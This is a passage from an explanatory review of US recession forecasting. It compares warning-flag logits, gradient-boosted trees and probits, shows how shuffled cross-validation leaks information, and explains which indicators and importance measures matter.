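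They replaced each series with a flag that equals 1 when the series is unusually weak:

$$z_{it}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i x_{it}\le Q_i(\tau)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for most series and −1 for the ten that tend to rise in recessions, such as unemployment and jobless claims, and $Q_i(\tau)$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the history of series $i$ lies.

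The researchers set $\tau$ from the data for 1960 to 1989. For each series, they ranked the value in every recession month against all the values from those years and took the median percentile. For example, if payroll growth in a typical recession month was at the 15th percentile, the figure for payrolls would be 15%. They set $\tau$ to the median of these figures across the 122 series and used that value for every series throughout the test. They chose the ridge penalty from 30 candidates by fitting on earlier blocks of the same data and comparing Brier scores on the next five years.

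A flag is a stump, a decision tree with one split, whose cut-off is preset. A ridge logit on 488 flags therefore closely resembles boosted stumps, except that it estimates only the weights, not the cut-offs.

The main competing models were the same ridge logit, XGBoost and a factor model, all using the raw series. The factor model condenses the series into eight principal components, which are weighted sums that capture as much of the common movement as possible, and fits a ridge logit to them. All the PR AUCs below are for forecasts of a single exact month, tested on the 420 months from 1990 to 2024. Guessing would score about 0.09.

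| Data and model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, ridge (the headline model) | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 |
| Raw series, ridge | 0.501 | 0.286 | 0.170 |
| Raw series, eight factors, ridge | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Raw series, XGBoost | 0.584 | 0.338 | 0.351 |
| Flags, XGBoost | 0.583 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| Flags, eight factors, ridge | 0.688 | 0.528 | 0.404 |
| Flags, eight factors, XGBoost | 0.686 | 0.567 | 0.315 |
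| Share of flags that are on, ridge | 0.541 | 0.365 | 0.190 |

XGBoost beat ridge at all three horizons when both used the raw series, but lost to it at all three when both used the flags. Switching from the raw series to flags raised ridge's score by more than switching from ridge to trees did, and flags did not improve the trees' score. Billakanti and Shin infer that the flags already contain most of the non-linearity that matters. If they are right, much of trees' advantage over a penalised logit comes from thresholds, and little from combinations of indicators.

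Counting the flags did much worse than weighting them, especially at 12 months. A count gives every flag the same weight, although some deserve more than others.

The flag model's advantage at 3 months came from recession months, when its mean squared error was 0.222, against 0.513 for XGBoost on raw data. In expansions XGBoost was better, with 0.015 against 0.031. XGBoost gave recessions too low a probability. Its 6-month forecasts for the 2001 recession rose only slightly above 20%, and its 12-month forecasts missed that recession entirely.

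### Are thresholds really what helped?

Trees can choose their own thresholds, so thresholds alone can't explain why a logit with preset thresholds beat them. One possible reason is that XGBoost had to estimate hundreds of cut-offs from a few recessions, while the flag model set all of its cut-offs with a single rule. Another is that the researchers tuned the ridge penalty but ran XGBoost on its default settings, which include a learning rate of 0.3, much higher than the rates that worked best for Friedman, and trees up to six levels deep. A better-tuned XGBoost might have closed some of the gap.

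The flag model also relied on past values. When Billakanti and Shin used only the current month's data, its PR AUC at 3 months fell to 0.594, about the same as XGBoost's 0.582. At 12 months it scored 0.274, below ridge on the raw series (0.311) and the raw factor model (0.380). It kept a clear lead over XGBoost only at 6 months. The headline result therefore depends on combining the flags with their past values, perhaps because a run of flags shows how long a series has been weak.

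The threshold rule also matters. At 12 months, a separate threshold for each sector of the economy raised the headline model's PR AUC from 0.398 to 0.508, while a separate threshold for each series lowered it to 0.313. Both rules are reasonable, and nobody could have known in 1989 which would do better.

In the main comparison at 6 months, the factor model on raw data scored higher than the headline model (0.408 against 0.370). It also had the best ROC AUC of the four main models at 6 months (0.895, against 0.861 for the flags) and at 12 months (0.843 against 0.826). Condensing the flags into factors gave much better 6-month forecasts than either model, so flags may still be useful at that horizon, but this was one of several variants that the researchers compared on the same test months.

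Billakanti and Shin also resampled the test months to see how much the scores might vary. At 3 months, the 95% interval for the flag model's PR AUC ran from 0.406 to 0.897. The table gives the share of resamples in which each competing model scored higher than the flag model.

| Rival on raw series | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 2.9% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Eight factors, ridge | 12.5% | 68.4% | 24.8% |
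| XGBoost | 2.4% | 35.6% | 32.9% |

The advantage looks solid over ridge on the raw series at 3 and 12 months, and over XGBoost at 3 months. The other comparisons are inconclusive. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because the resampling used blocks averaging 7 months at the shorter horizons and 12 at the longest, which often split the 18-month recession of 2008–09.

A second test makes the gap between the two models look more decisive. The researchers fitted a probit that predicts recession months from both models' forecasts, to see whether either adds information to the other. At 6 months the flag model's forecasts were highly significant and XGBoost's were not (p = 0.29), yet XGBoost had outperformed the flag model in more than a third of the resamples at that horizon. The resampling is the better guide because the test data include just four recessions.

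The claim about thresholds is plausible on this evidence. Boosted stumps can use thresholds but not combinations, so a cleaner experiment would compare them with deeper trees on the raw series, after tuning both on data before 1990. Billakanti and Shin report no such comparison.

### Probabilities that barely beat a constant

The four main models clearly beat a constant forecast of the test period's base rate only at 3 months. The comparison is slightly more favourable to the models if the constant is one that a forecaster could have known in 1989. If Billakanti and Shin counted peak months as recession months, as their figures imply, the recession rate for 1960–89 was 17.8% (64 months in 360), and forecasting that rate every month from 1990 would have given a Brier score of 0.093. The flag model beats that score at all horizons, with 0.049 at 3 months, 0.082 at 6 and 0.087 at 12, though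 not by much at 6 and 12 months.

An oddity in the published scores may explain part of this. A logit using only the current share of flags had a Brier score of 0.253 at 12 months, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every month. An ordinary logit with one weak predictor should give probabilities near the base rate and score about 0.09. The most likely explanation is that the code gave recession months extra weight, although the likelihood function Billakanti and Shin print has no such weights. If so, the other logits' probabilities may also be too high, and recalibrating them could improve their Brier scores.

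### No yield-curve probit among the rivals

The comparison lacks the traditional benchmark, a probit or logit fitted to the raw yield spread. Billakanti and Shin tested models with a single spread, the 10-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, but they gave the raw spread only to XGBoost and fitted a logit only to the spread's flag. XGBoost is a poor substitute for that benchmark because it has to approximate a smooth curve with steps.

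Their single-spread results still raise doubts about the value of a hundred indicators a year ahead. At 12 months, a logit using one spread's flag and its three past values had a PR AUC of 0.384, almost the same as the 0.398 from all 122 series, though its Brier score was much worse (0.121 against 0.087). At 3 months its PR AUC was only 0.264, against 0.718 from all the series, so the other series clearly helped there. Choi and colleagues also found that the ordinary term spread forecast better at the longer horizon, with a ROC AUC of 0.521 at 3 months and 0.846 at 12, although their test months differ.

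Ten indicators may be enough. Billakanti and Shin repeated the flag exercise with ten standard series, including two interest-rate spreads, employment, jobless claims, housing starts and the S&P 500. The PR AUCs were 0.721, 0.485 and 0.451 at 3, 6 and 12 months, equal to the full set's at 3 months and higher at 6 and 12. The full set had better Brier scores at all three horizons. They took the ten from earlier work on recessions, and warn that a forecaster would not know in advance which ones to pick. By 2025 that earlier work already reflected how indicators had behaved in several of the test recessions.

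Starting with fewer data series still leaves a problem of choice. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) uses only the unemployment and job-vacancy rates, and aims to detect a recession that has begun, which is easier than forecasting one. Filtering and combining the two series in different ways produced 95,832 possible indicators, of which 1,028 could identify every US recession from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm, given suitable thresholds. Because these all fit the past perfectly, Michaillat had to choose between them by checking which selection rules would have worked on later episodes. The rules that gave the earliest first warnings in the training data were among the worst on those episodes.

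## Do machine-learning methods beat the probit in direct comparisons?

Researchers who have compared the probit directly with machine-learning methods disagree about which forecasts recessions better. In one broad comparison, machine learning did better at every horizon, but in another, by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, the probit did better. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the second comparison left out most of the methods that did best in the first.

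### The case for machine learning

Vrontos, Galakis and Vrontos (2021) report the most favourable results for machine learning in *Modeling and predicting U.S. recessions using machine learning techniques*. They tested a wide range of methods on many well-known economic and financial indicators, along with some less studied ones, and scored the forecasts on many measures. Penalised logits, k-nearest neighbours and Bayesian generalised linear models largely outperformed ordinary logits and probits at short, medium and long horizons.

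A nearest-neighbours forecast comes from the past months that most resemble the present one. The program compares this month's indicators with those of every month in the training data, picks the $k$ closest months, and reports the share that a recession followed:

$$\hat p_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s\in N_k(t)} y_{s+h}$$

Here $N_k(t)$ is the set of the $k$ closest months. If $k$ is 10 and a recession followed three of them, the forecast is 30%.

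A Bayesian generalised linear model for recessions is a logit or probit that starts from a prior belief about the coefficients, usually that they are small, and updates it using the data. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable coefficients are the same as those of a ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$.

So two of the three winners are the old regression with penalised coefficients. Vrontos and colleagues list classification and regression trees among their keywords, but their summary of the winners includes neither random forests nor boosting. Their result supports penalties well but gives much less support to trees. Chung's ordinary logit broke down with 25 series, so beating that benchmark is not much of an achievement.

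### The same predictors for every method

Puglia and Tucker set up a more even contest. They chose nine predictors:

- the term spread,
- the federal funds rate,
- the three-month change in the S&P 500,
- the excess bond premium,
- the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions,
- the three-month change in the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index,
- the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index of business conditions,
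- the recession probability from the Survey of Professional Forecasters,
- the six-month change in the term premium on 5-year Treasuries.

From these they built 104 sets of one to eight predictors, starting with each predictor alone and then adding to the combinations that did well. They also built one set of 12 and one of 20, which included extra series that were mostly noise or near-copies of the others, to see which methods would still perform well.

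Six algorithms were tested on each of the 106 sets: the probit, random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM (another program for gradient boosting), a small neural network and a support-vector machine. They predicted whether there would be a recession in any of the next 12 months, and were scored on accuracy. A neural network passes weighted sums of the predictors through layers of simple non-linear functions. A support-vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two kinds of month.

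Puglia and Tucker then scored everything twice, using the same data but two different ways of separating training months from test months.

### What shuffling gives away

Puglia and Tucker first used k-fold cross-validation, the usual method in machine learning. They shuffled the months and divided them into $k$ parts, called folds, with $k = 5$. They then fitted the model on all but one fold, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every fold. This works well for data such as credit-card applications, where one row reveals little about the next, but consecutive months are related.

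If the shuffle puts June 2008 in the test fold, every other month has about an 80% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that at least one of May and July 2008 is there is about 96%. Either month nearly reveals the correct answer for June, which was yes because the recession lasted another year. May's 12-month window runs from June 2008 to May 2009 and June's from July 2008 to June 2009, so the two outcomes depend on eleven of the same months. The predictors also overlap, since June's three-month change in share prices has two months in common with May's, and its six-month change in the term premium has five.

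The correct answer was yes for 30 months in a row, from December 2006 to May 2009. With June 2008 in the test fold, about 23 of the other 29 months would be in the training data. A tree can isolate the small range of predictor values where those months lie, and June 2008 will fall within it. Nearest neighbours would benefit more directly, because the months most similar to June 2008 would often be May and July. A probit gains much less, since it has too few coefficients to fit a single episode closely. Machine-learning researchers use the term leakage for training on information that a forecaster could not have had, such as the July 2008 figures in June.

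### Training on past cycles, testing on the next

For their alternative, Puglia and Tucker divided the data into seven business cycles, each running from the start of an expansion to the last month of a recession, except the seventh, which had not yet reached a recession. They fitted each model on the first three cycles and tested it on the fourth, then fitted it on the first four and tested it on the fifth, and so on. The four test cycles run from December 1982 to June 2019, and a model's score is the unweighted average of its accuracy in each.

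These are the averages across all 106 sets of predictors:

| Algorithm | Shuffled folds | Time-ordered cycles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.063 |
| Random forest | 0.926 | 0.854 | 0.072 |
| XGBoost | 0.925 | 0.863 | 0.062 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.921 | 0.854 | 0.067 |
| Neural network | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.053 |
| Probit | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.033 |

The probit moved from last place to first. Its accuracy fell by less than half as much as the random forest's.

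The loss of skill is larger than the drop in accuracy, because always forecasting "no recession" scores higher in the time-ordered test. That forecast would be right in 74.6% of all 558 months, but the official dates imply that it would average about 83% over the four test cycles. The algorithms therefore beat it by 16 to 18 percentage points with shuffled folds and by only 3 to 5 in time order.

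The leakage is clearest with the set of 20 predictors. With shuffled folds, the random forest's accuracy was 0.968, one of the higher scores in the study. When the data were kept in time order, it was 0.710, well below the accuracy of never forecasting a recession.

Not all of the drop comes from leakage. The time-ordered models were also trained on less data and tested on cycles that might differ from earlier ones, though a real forecaster has those problems too.

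### How solid is the probit's win?

The results for each test cycle, again averaged over the 106 sets, make it doubtful that this study proves the probit is the better method. The "never" column follows from the official recession dates, counting peak months as recession months, as Puglia and Tucker did.

| Test cycle | Months | "Never" | Probit | LightGBM | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
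| Dec 1982 – Mar 1991 | 100 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.794 |
| Apr 1991 – Nov 2001 | 128 | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Dec 2001 – Jun 2009 | 91 | 0.670 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| Jul 2009 – Jun 2019 | 120 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| Average | | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.854 |

Most of the probit's lead over gradient boosting comes from the 1991–2001 cycle, when it beat LightGBM by 4.5 percentage points, or about six months out of 128. Without that cycle, the probit and XGBoost would both average 0.872 and LightGBM 0.870. Puglia and Tucker describe the probit's advantage as broad across cycles, which is true against the random forest, the neural network and the support-vector machine. But both boosting programs beat the probit in the first cycle, and LightGBM tied with it in the last.

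In the first test cycle, none of the methods did much better than always answering "no". The training data explain much of this. They ran from January 1973 to November 1982 and included three recessions. The correct answer was "yes" in 72 of those 119 months but in only 20 of the 100 months in the cycle that followed, so any model fitted to the training data would have predicted recessions too often.

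The last cycle has the opposite problem. It contains no recession, so a model can lose points there only by raising a false alarm. Puglia and Tucker used accuracy because the ROC AUC and the PR AUC are undefined for a period without a recession, though they note that the Brier score would have worked. Writing in 2019, they coded every month up to June 2019 as "no recession within a year". The official peak turned out to be February 2020, so a recession did follow within a year of the last five months. A model that reacted to the inversion of May 2019 therefore lost points for a forecast that came true, albeit because of a pandemic.

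The tuning was also unfair to the newer methods. Within each training period, Puglia and Tucker still shuffled the months to choose settings such as the number and depth of trees. They kept the test months out of the tuning, so it did not contaminate the final scores. But shuffling leaks information between the months used to fit the models and those used to compare settings, which favours settings that make a model flexible enough to memorise episodes. The probit has no settings to choose, so it was unaffected. Puglia and Tucker limited the damage by capping the depth of most trees at three to five levels, and they consider it an open question whether tuning needs to respect time order at all. Tuning on whole past cycles would have tested the trees more fairly.

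They also fitted each model only once per cycle, so the model that forecast 2008 was fitted without any data after November 2001. A forecaster would refit every month or quarter. This might help flexible methods more than a probit, although the extra months before 2008 contained no new recession.

Finally, the averages include many predictor sets that nobody would choose. With only the term spread and the funds rate, the random forest's accuracy was 0.483, against 0.797 for the probit. With the funds rate alone, the figures were 0.558 and 0.746. These two sets account for about a fifth of the overall gap between the forest and the probit. When Puglia and Tucker adjusted for there being more sets of some sizes than others, the probit's lead over LightGBM shrank from 0.013 to 0.007.

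### Were the differences significant?

The formal tests use eight sets of predictors, ranging from the term spread alone to eight predictors, each chosen because it performed well for its size. Cochran's Q test checks whether all six algorithms could be equally accurate on a given set. A low p-value means at least one of them probably differs. The last two columns give accuracy on the time-ordered test, with the best of the three tree ensembles in each row.

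| Predictors in the set | p-value, all six algorithms equal | Probit | Best tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (term spread) | below 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| 2 (plus the leading index) | 0.121 | 0.917 | 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.915 | 0.907 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.908 |
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.894 | 0.898 |

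For half of the sets, the six algorithms did not differ significantly at the 5% level. For the other half, Puglia and Tucker compared the algorithms in pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores the months that both got right or both got wrong. If $B$ is the number of months that only the first got right, and $C$ the number that only the second did, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|B-C|-1)^2}{B+C}$$

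With 20 such months for one algorithm and 8 for the other, it is $11^2/28 = 4.3$, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

On the term spread alone, the probit significantly beat the random forest and LightGBM but not XGBoost. With four predictors, it beat only LightGBM among the tree ensembles. With six, LightGBM beat the probit (p = 0.030), and the neural network beat every other method. With seven, the probit did not differ significantly from any other method. The probit therefore did not significantly beat all three tree ensembles with any of these predictor sets. These p-values also seem too small, because the test treats months as independent although errors cluster in consecutive months.

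With the term spread as the only input, every algorithm scored below the 0.829 achieved by never predicting a recession, even though the spread ranks months by recession risk fairly well at this horizon.

Puglia and Tucker blame the machine-learning methods' weak results on the data. Online retailers may collect as many observations in a minute as economists have for half a century, and the economists' observations are correlated and span several policy eras. Puglia and Tucker still recommend adding the newer methods to the standard tools, partly for a benefit that their accuracy scores could not measure.

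### Same cut-off, different probabilities

When fitted to the full sample with the term spread alone, all six algorithms give a 50% recession probability at a similar spread, between 0.02 and 0.36 percentage points. Only 31 of the 558 months fall in that range, so the models would classify almost every month alike. But as the spread falls, the machine-learning probabilities rise faster than the probit's. At a spread of 0.14, roughly its level in October 2019, the machine-learning methods gave an average recession probability of 58% and the probit gave 55%. If the spread fell by another half a point, the machine-learning probability would pass 85%. The probit would not reach that level until the spread had fallen by about 1.6 points.

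Whenever the spread was below −0.5 in the data, a recession was under way or less than a year off, which favours the steeper curve. However, most of those months come from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the probit's gentle slope offers some protection in case the pattern does not hold in other periods. A Brier score on the test cycles would show which curve gave better probabilities, but Puglia and Tucker do not report one.

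### Letting an algorithm choose the maturities

A narrower way to improve on the traditional model is to keep its form and let an algorithm pick the interest rates. Choi and colleagues tested the pair of Treasury yields that their lasso logit had chosen, and the usual 10-year and 3-month pair, in two versions each. One used the simple difference between the yields, and the other gave each yield its own coefficient. The target was a recession in one exact month, with training data from June 1961 to December 1995 and a test from 1996 to July 2020. These are the ROC AUCs:

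| Predictor | 3 months, training | 3 months, test | 12 months, training | 12 months, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spread | 0.794 | 0.521 | 0.894 | 0.846 |
| Standard pair, free coefficients | 0.901 | 0.519 | 0.915 | 0.836 |
| Chosen pair, simple spread | 0.810 | 0.523 | 0.892 | 0.861 |
| Chosen pair, free coefficients | 0.902 | 0.529 | 0.919 | 0.850 |

One extra coefficient was enough to overfit. At 3 months, freeing the coefficients of the standard pair raised the ROC AUC in the training data from 0.794 to 0.901 but did nothing for the test. A little algebra shows what the extra coefficient does. If $l$ is the long yield and $s$ the short one,

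$$\beta_l\, l+\beta_s\, s=\beta_l\,(l-s)+(\beta_l+\beta_s)\,s$$

so free coefficients amount to the ordinary spread plus the level of short-term rates. This is close to the model with the funds rate that Wright favoured. The level separated recessions from expansions well before 1996 and hardly at all afterwards. Puglia and Tucker's worst sets of predictors also tended to include the funds rate.

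Choosing the maturities did less harm than leaving the coefficients unrestricted. The simple spread between the chosen pair matched or beat the standard spread at most horizons, by at most 0.017.

Choi and colleagues' finding of no significant gain rests on a test that no model could have passed. They divided the likelihood of the test outcomes under each model by the likelihood under the standard spread, and required a ratio of at least $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. The highest ratio in their main test was 1.026, but the published ratios are averages per month. The standard spread's average log-likelihood at 12 months was −0.258, so even a model that forecast every month perfectly would have reached only $e^{0.258}=1.29$. Multiplying the ratios over all 295 test months would make the test too lenient, because it would treat the months as independent. The better argument for keeping the standard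 spread is that the improvements in ROC AUC are tiny and the chosen maturities keep changing.

Choi and colleagues present their result as support for Puglia and Tucker, but they also cite three earlier studies that claim the opposite. Between them, those studies used support-vector machines, boosted trees and an elastic net.

### What separates the studies?

| Study | Newer methods used | They competed with | Horizon | Which came out ahead |
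|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrontos and colleagues | Many economic and financial indicators | Ordinary logit and probit | Short, medium and long | Penalised logit, nearest neighbours, Bayesian regression |
| Chung | 25 series | Logit on the same series | One month, up to 12 months ahead | Penalised logits |
| Berge | 18 indicators | Best single indicator at each date | One month, up to 24 months ahead | Boosting, though not significantly on squared error from 6 months on |
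| Puglia and Tucker | 1 to 20 predictors | Probit on the same predictors | Any of the next 12 months | Trees with shuffled folds, probit in time order |
| Choi and colleagues | Two of nine Treasury yields | Standard term spread | One month, 3 to 24 months ahead | No clear winner |

The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement. Newer methods do best when the regression is at a disadvantage, either because it uses a long list of indicators without a penalty or because it has a single predictor while they have many. In Rademacher's German example of the second case, models with up to eleven selected indicators beat a probit that used only the term spread. The probit did about as well as the newer methods when both used the same short list, as in Puglia and Tucker's sets of two to five predictors.

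The number of predictors matters for the same reason. On Puglia and Tucker's time-ordered test, the probit scored 0.906 with 12 predictors but only 0.749 with 20, below both "never" and XGBoost's 0.867. The standard error of that 0.749 is 0.142, so this is only a hint, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Penalised regression could be a remedy, as well as trees. Puglia and Tucker did not test the penalised logit, but it did well for Vrontos and colleagues, and Billakanti and Shin found that a penalised regression on warning flags could compete with XGBoost.

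Validation is the only one of these differences that anyone has isolated. Puglia and Tucker changed only the validation method between their two rankings, and the order nearly reversed. Any result in which trees beat a probit on shuffled months therefore deserves less weight, and partial shuffling deserves some suspicion too. As an example, Puglia and Tucker point to work on European financial crises by Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin, who found that machine learning did better. They respected time order when they tested their models but not when they tuned them.

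The forecast horizon has no consistent effect on which method is more accurate. *Do leading indicators forecast U.S. recessions?* (Plakandaras, Cunado and colleagues, 2017) found probits more accurate up to six months ahead and support-vector machines more accurate beyond that. The paper's keywords mention dynamic probits, which use the recent state of the economy and should be most accurate at short horizons, so the pattern may be due as much to the type of probit as to the horizon. But the support-vector machine tied for last in Puglia and Tucker's time-ordered test, which used a 12-month window.

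## Do payrolls, production and sentiment add to what interest rates say?

Payrolls, industrial production and jobless claims help a great deal to recognise a recession that has begun or is a few months away. They are less useful for forecasting six months ahead, and a year ahead they add little to forecasts based on interest-rate spreads.

Berge shows this pattern by fitting a logit to one indicator at a time. The table gives ROC AUCs for forecasting whether a specific month will be in recession, using data from January 1973 to June 2013. The scores are in-sample, which matters little with a single predictor.

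| Indicator | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spread | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Payroll growth | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Industrial production | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Jobless claims | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Housing permits | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Payrolls and production do well at the shortest horizon partly because the NBER committee uses them to date recessions. A year before a recession, employers are usually still hiring, so payroll growth looks much as it does in any other expansion month. The term spread is more useful a year ahead than at the start of a recession, because by then the Fed has usually begun cutting short-term rates, which makes the yield curve steeper again.

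An indicator that does badly alone could still improve a forecast that already includes the term spread. Berge provides some evidence on this by comparing the coefficients in a linear boosting model, which chose among 18 indicators, with those in an ordinary logit that includes all 18. For the current month, the boosting coefficient was 66% of the logit coefficient for payrolls, 50% for claims and 40% for production, while the spread got no weight. At 6 months, it was 66% for the spread, 56% for payrolls and 31% for claims. At 12 months, it was 180% for the spread and 3% for payrolls, while claims and production dropped out.

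Housing permits looked like an exception until the 2007–09 recession. In Berge's out-of-sample test, Bayesian model averaging gave them more than a 70% probability of belonging in the 12-month model until 2007, but that probability fell to zero after the recession.

Billakanti and Shin compared forecasts that used only one spread, the 10-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, with forecasts that used all 122 series. For XGBoost on raw data, the extra series raised the PR AUC from 0.367 to 0.584 at 3 months, from 0.242 to 0.338 at 6 and from 0.255 to 0.351 at 12 (exact-month target, tested on 1990–2024). For their logit on warning flags, the extra series added almost nothing at 12 months. The extra series also include other spreads and share prices, so even XGBoost's 12-month gain may not come from payrolls or production at all.

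In Puglia and Tucker's time-ordered test, the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index of real activity predicted recessions better than the term spread when each was used alone. The index combines jobless claims, payrolls, production, income, sales and GDP. Their target helps explain this, because it covers any recession month in the next 12, including the next few months, which real indicators predict best. The spread was also easy to beat, because it was less accurate than a forecast that never predicts a recession.

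Adding the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index to the term spread greatly improved Puglia and Tucker's forecasts, but adding more predictors did not consistently improve them further. The index also includes a term spread, along with real indicators such as new orders, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the real indicators.

### How to measure importance

Most researchers do not refit their model with and without each indicator. They fit it once and calculate how much it relies on each.

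For tree models the usual measure is split gain. Ng uses a version for boosted stumps:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m\,\mathbf{1}(\text{stump } m \text{ splits on indicator } j)$$

Here $M$ is the number of stumps and $g_m$ is the improvement in squared error from stump $m$. She rescales the scores to sum to 100.

Permutation importance works for any model. The researcher shuffles one indicator's values across months, so that January 1975 might get a payroll figure from 2003, and measures how much accuracy falls.

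Shapley values divide up a single forecast. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. With $m$ predictors in a set $f$, predictor $i$ gets

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{s\subseteq f\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|s|!\,(m-|s|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(s\cup\{i\})-v(s)\bigr]$$

where $v(s)$ is the forecast when only the predictors in $s$ are available. This is the average amount that $i$ adds over every order in which the predictors could join. Take an invented month in which the curve is inverted and payrolls are falling:

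| Predictors available | Recession probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 15% |
| Term spread only | 30% |
| Payrolls only | 25% |
| Both | 60% |

If the spread is added first, it contributes 15 points and payrolls then contribute 30. If payrolls are added first, they contribute 10 and the spread then contributes 35. The Shapley values are the averages, 25 points for the spread and 20 for payrolls, which together account for the whole rise from 15% to 60%. Alone, the spread would add 15 points and payrolls 10, for a total of 25. The other 20 points come from combining them, and the Shapley values split those equally.

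An exact calculation may require refitting the model on every subset of predictors, or 256 subsets for eight predictors, so Puglia and Tucker use approximations. Unlike the other two measures, this one gives a separate breakdown for each month, so researchers can compare business cycles.

### Why rankings are unreliable

Adding an exact copy of the term spread to the invented model leaves its forecasts unchanged, but the Shapley values become 10.8 points for each spread and 23.3 for payrolls. Payrolls move from second place to first, although the copy adds no information.

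Near-copies of a predictor also distort the other importance measures. Split gain can go almost entirely to whichever spread fits the training months slightly better. Permutation shuffles one copy but leaves the other intact, so both can look dispensable. Shuffling also creates months that could hardly occur, such as one with a deeply inverted 10-year spread and a steep 7-year one. These problems arise in practice because FRED-MD contains many near-copies of this kind.

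Importance measures also describe the fitted model, which may predict new data poorly. Puglia and Tucker calculated theirs on the same months they used to fit the models, after tuning on shuffled months. They say it is unclear whether this is valid, though they expect it to affect the relative importance of predictors less than forecast accuracy.

A high score also doesn't show that an indicator causes recessions. If the Treasury steepened the yield curve by selling more long-term bonds, a model that relies on the term spread would give a lower probability of recession, even though the actual risk might not have fallen.

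### What the rankings show

In Billakanti and Shin's 3-month models, spreads over the federal funds rate rank highest in both lists of predictors. The flag model's top three are the spreads of the 3-month, 1-year and 6-month Treasury yields, and its top ten includes money supply and share prices but no employment series. In the XGBoost list, the 5-year spread ranks first with a score of 93.7, and total employment ranks sixth with 26.5.

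As a group, labour-market series made up 27–28% of the flag model's total importance in the year before each of the four recessions from 1990 to 2020, slightly more than interest rates and spreads at 24–27%. The labour market's share is spread over many series, none of which ranks highly individually. In the XGBoost model, by contrast, interest rates and spreads accounted for 44–66% and the labour market for 20–30%.

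Billakanti and Shin see the flag model's steady sector shares as a sign of robustness and suspect that XGBoost's shares change because it overfits. They may be right, but a ridge penalty tends to spread weight over all the series, so the flag model's shares partly reflect how many series each sector contains. Those shares would be fairly stable even if the warning had come from different sectors each time.

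Spreads also dominated the short list of predictors that mattered in Ng's full-sample models. The most useful was the 6-month Treasury yield minus the funds rate at 3 and 6 months, and the 10-year yield minus the funds rate at 12 months. No payroll, production or claims series was on her 3-month list, which seems to contradict Berge. However, her model's inputs also included whether the economy had been in recession four months earlier, which probably captured much of the same information.

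Ng's separate models for the two halves of her sample ranked the predictors differently. The table adds up the importance of all the interest-rate spreads she lists, including spreads between corporate yields and the funds rate. She lists only predictors that score above 2 out of 100.

| Months used to fit the model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 1986 | 75 | 89 | 69 |
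| From September 1986 | 10 | 36 | 81 |

In the later period, spreads lost most of their importance for forecasts 3 and 6 months ahead but gained some at 12 months. At 6 months, bank lending and the production of non-durable materials became two of the three most important predictors. At 3 months, whether the economy had recently been in recession became the most important predictor. These changes fit the pattern across horizons, though the later model was trained on only three recessions.

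Ng concludes that some employment series helped to predict the two most recent recessions in her data, those of 2001 and 2007–09, when spreads were uninformative. Her results give this only weak support. Government employment was the top predictor in her 3- and 6-month models before the 2001 recession, but neither model gave a signal. The only clear signal before that recession came from the 12-month model, which relied mostly on the 5-year spread. For the 6-month model's signal in May 2007, Ng lists government employment as the top predictor in a table but names the 5-year spread in the text.

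By fitting a probit to each predictor separately, Puglia and Tucker also found that the warning signs differed between recessions. Strong inversions and high short-term rates came before the recessions up to the early 1980s, while a high excess bond premium came before those after 1991. The recession of 1990–91 showed up more clearly in the two economic indexes and in professional forecasters' recession probabilities than in financial data.

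### Consumer and business surveys

Surveys are published quickly, and they might add information that markets and production figures lack, because respondents report directly on conditions and plans. In the best-known business survey, purchasing managers at 250 companies in 21 industries report on orders, production, employment, deliveries and inventories. According to Ng, the results come out on the first business day of the next month and are never revised. The survey's main limitation is that it covers only manufacturing, a shrinking part of the economy.

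The purchasing managers' index did poorly in Berge's single-indicator test, with ROC AUCs of 0.69 for the current month, 0.68 at 6 months and 0.62 at 12. His linear boosting model gave it no weight at any of these horizons. But the test probably understates the index's value, because Berge used its change over three months even though the index already measures whether business is getting better or worse. If the index fell to a very low level and stayed there for three months, his measure would show no change.

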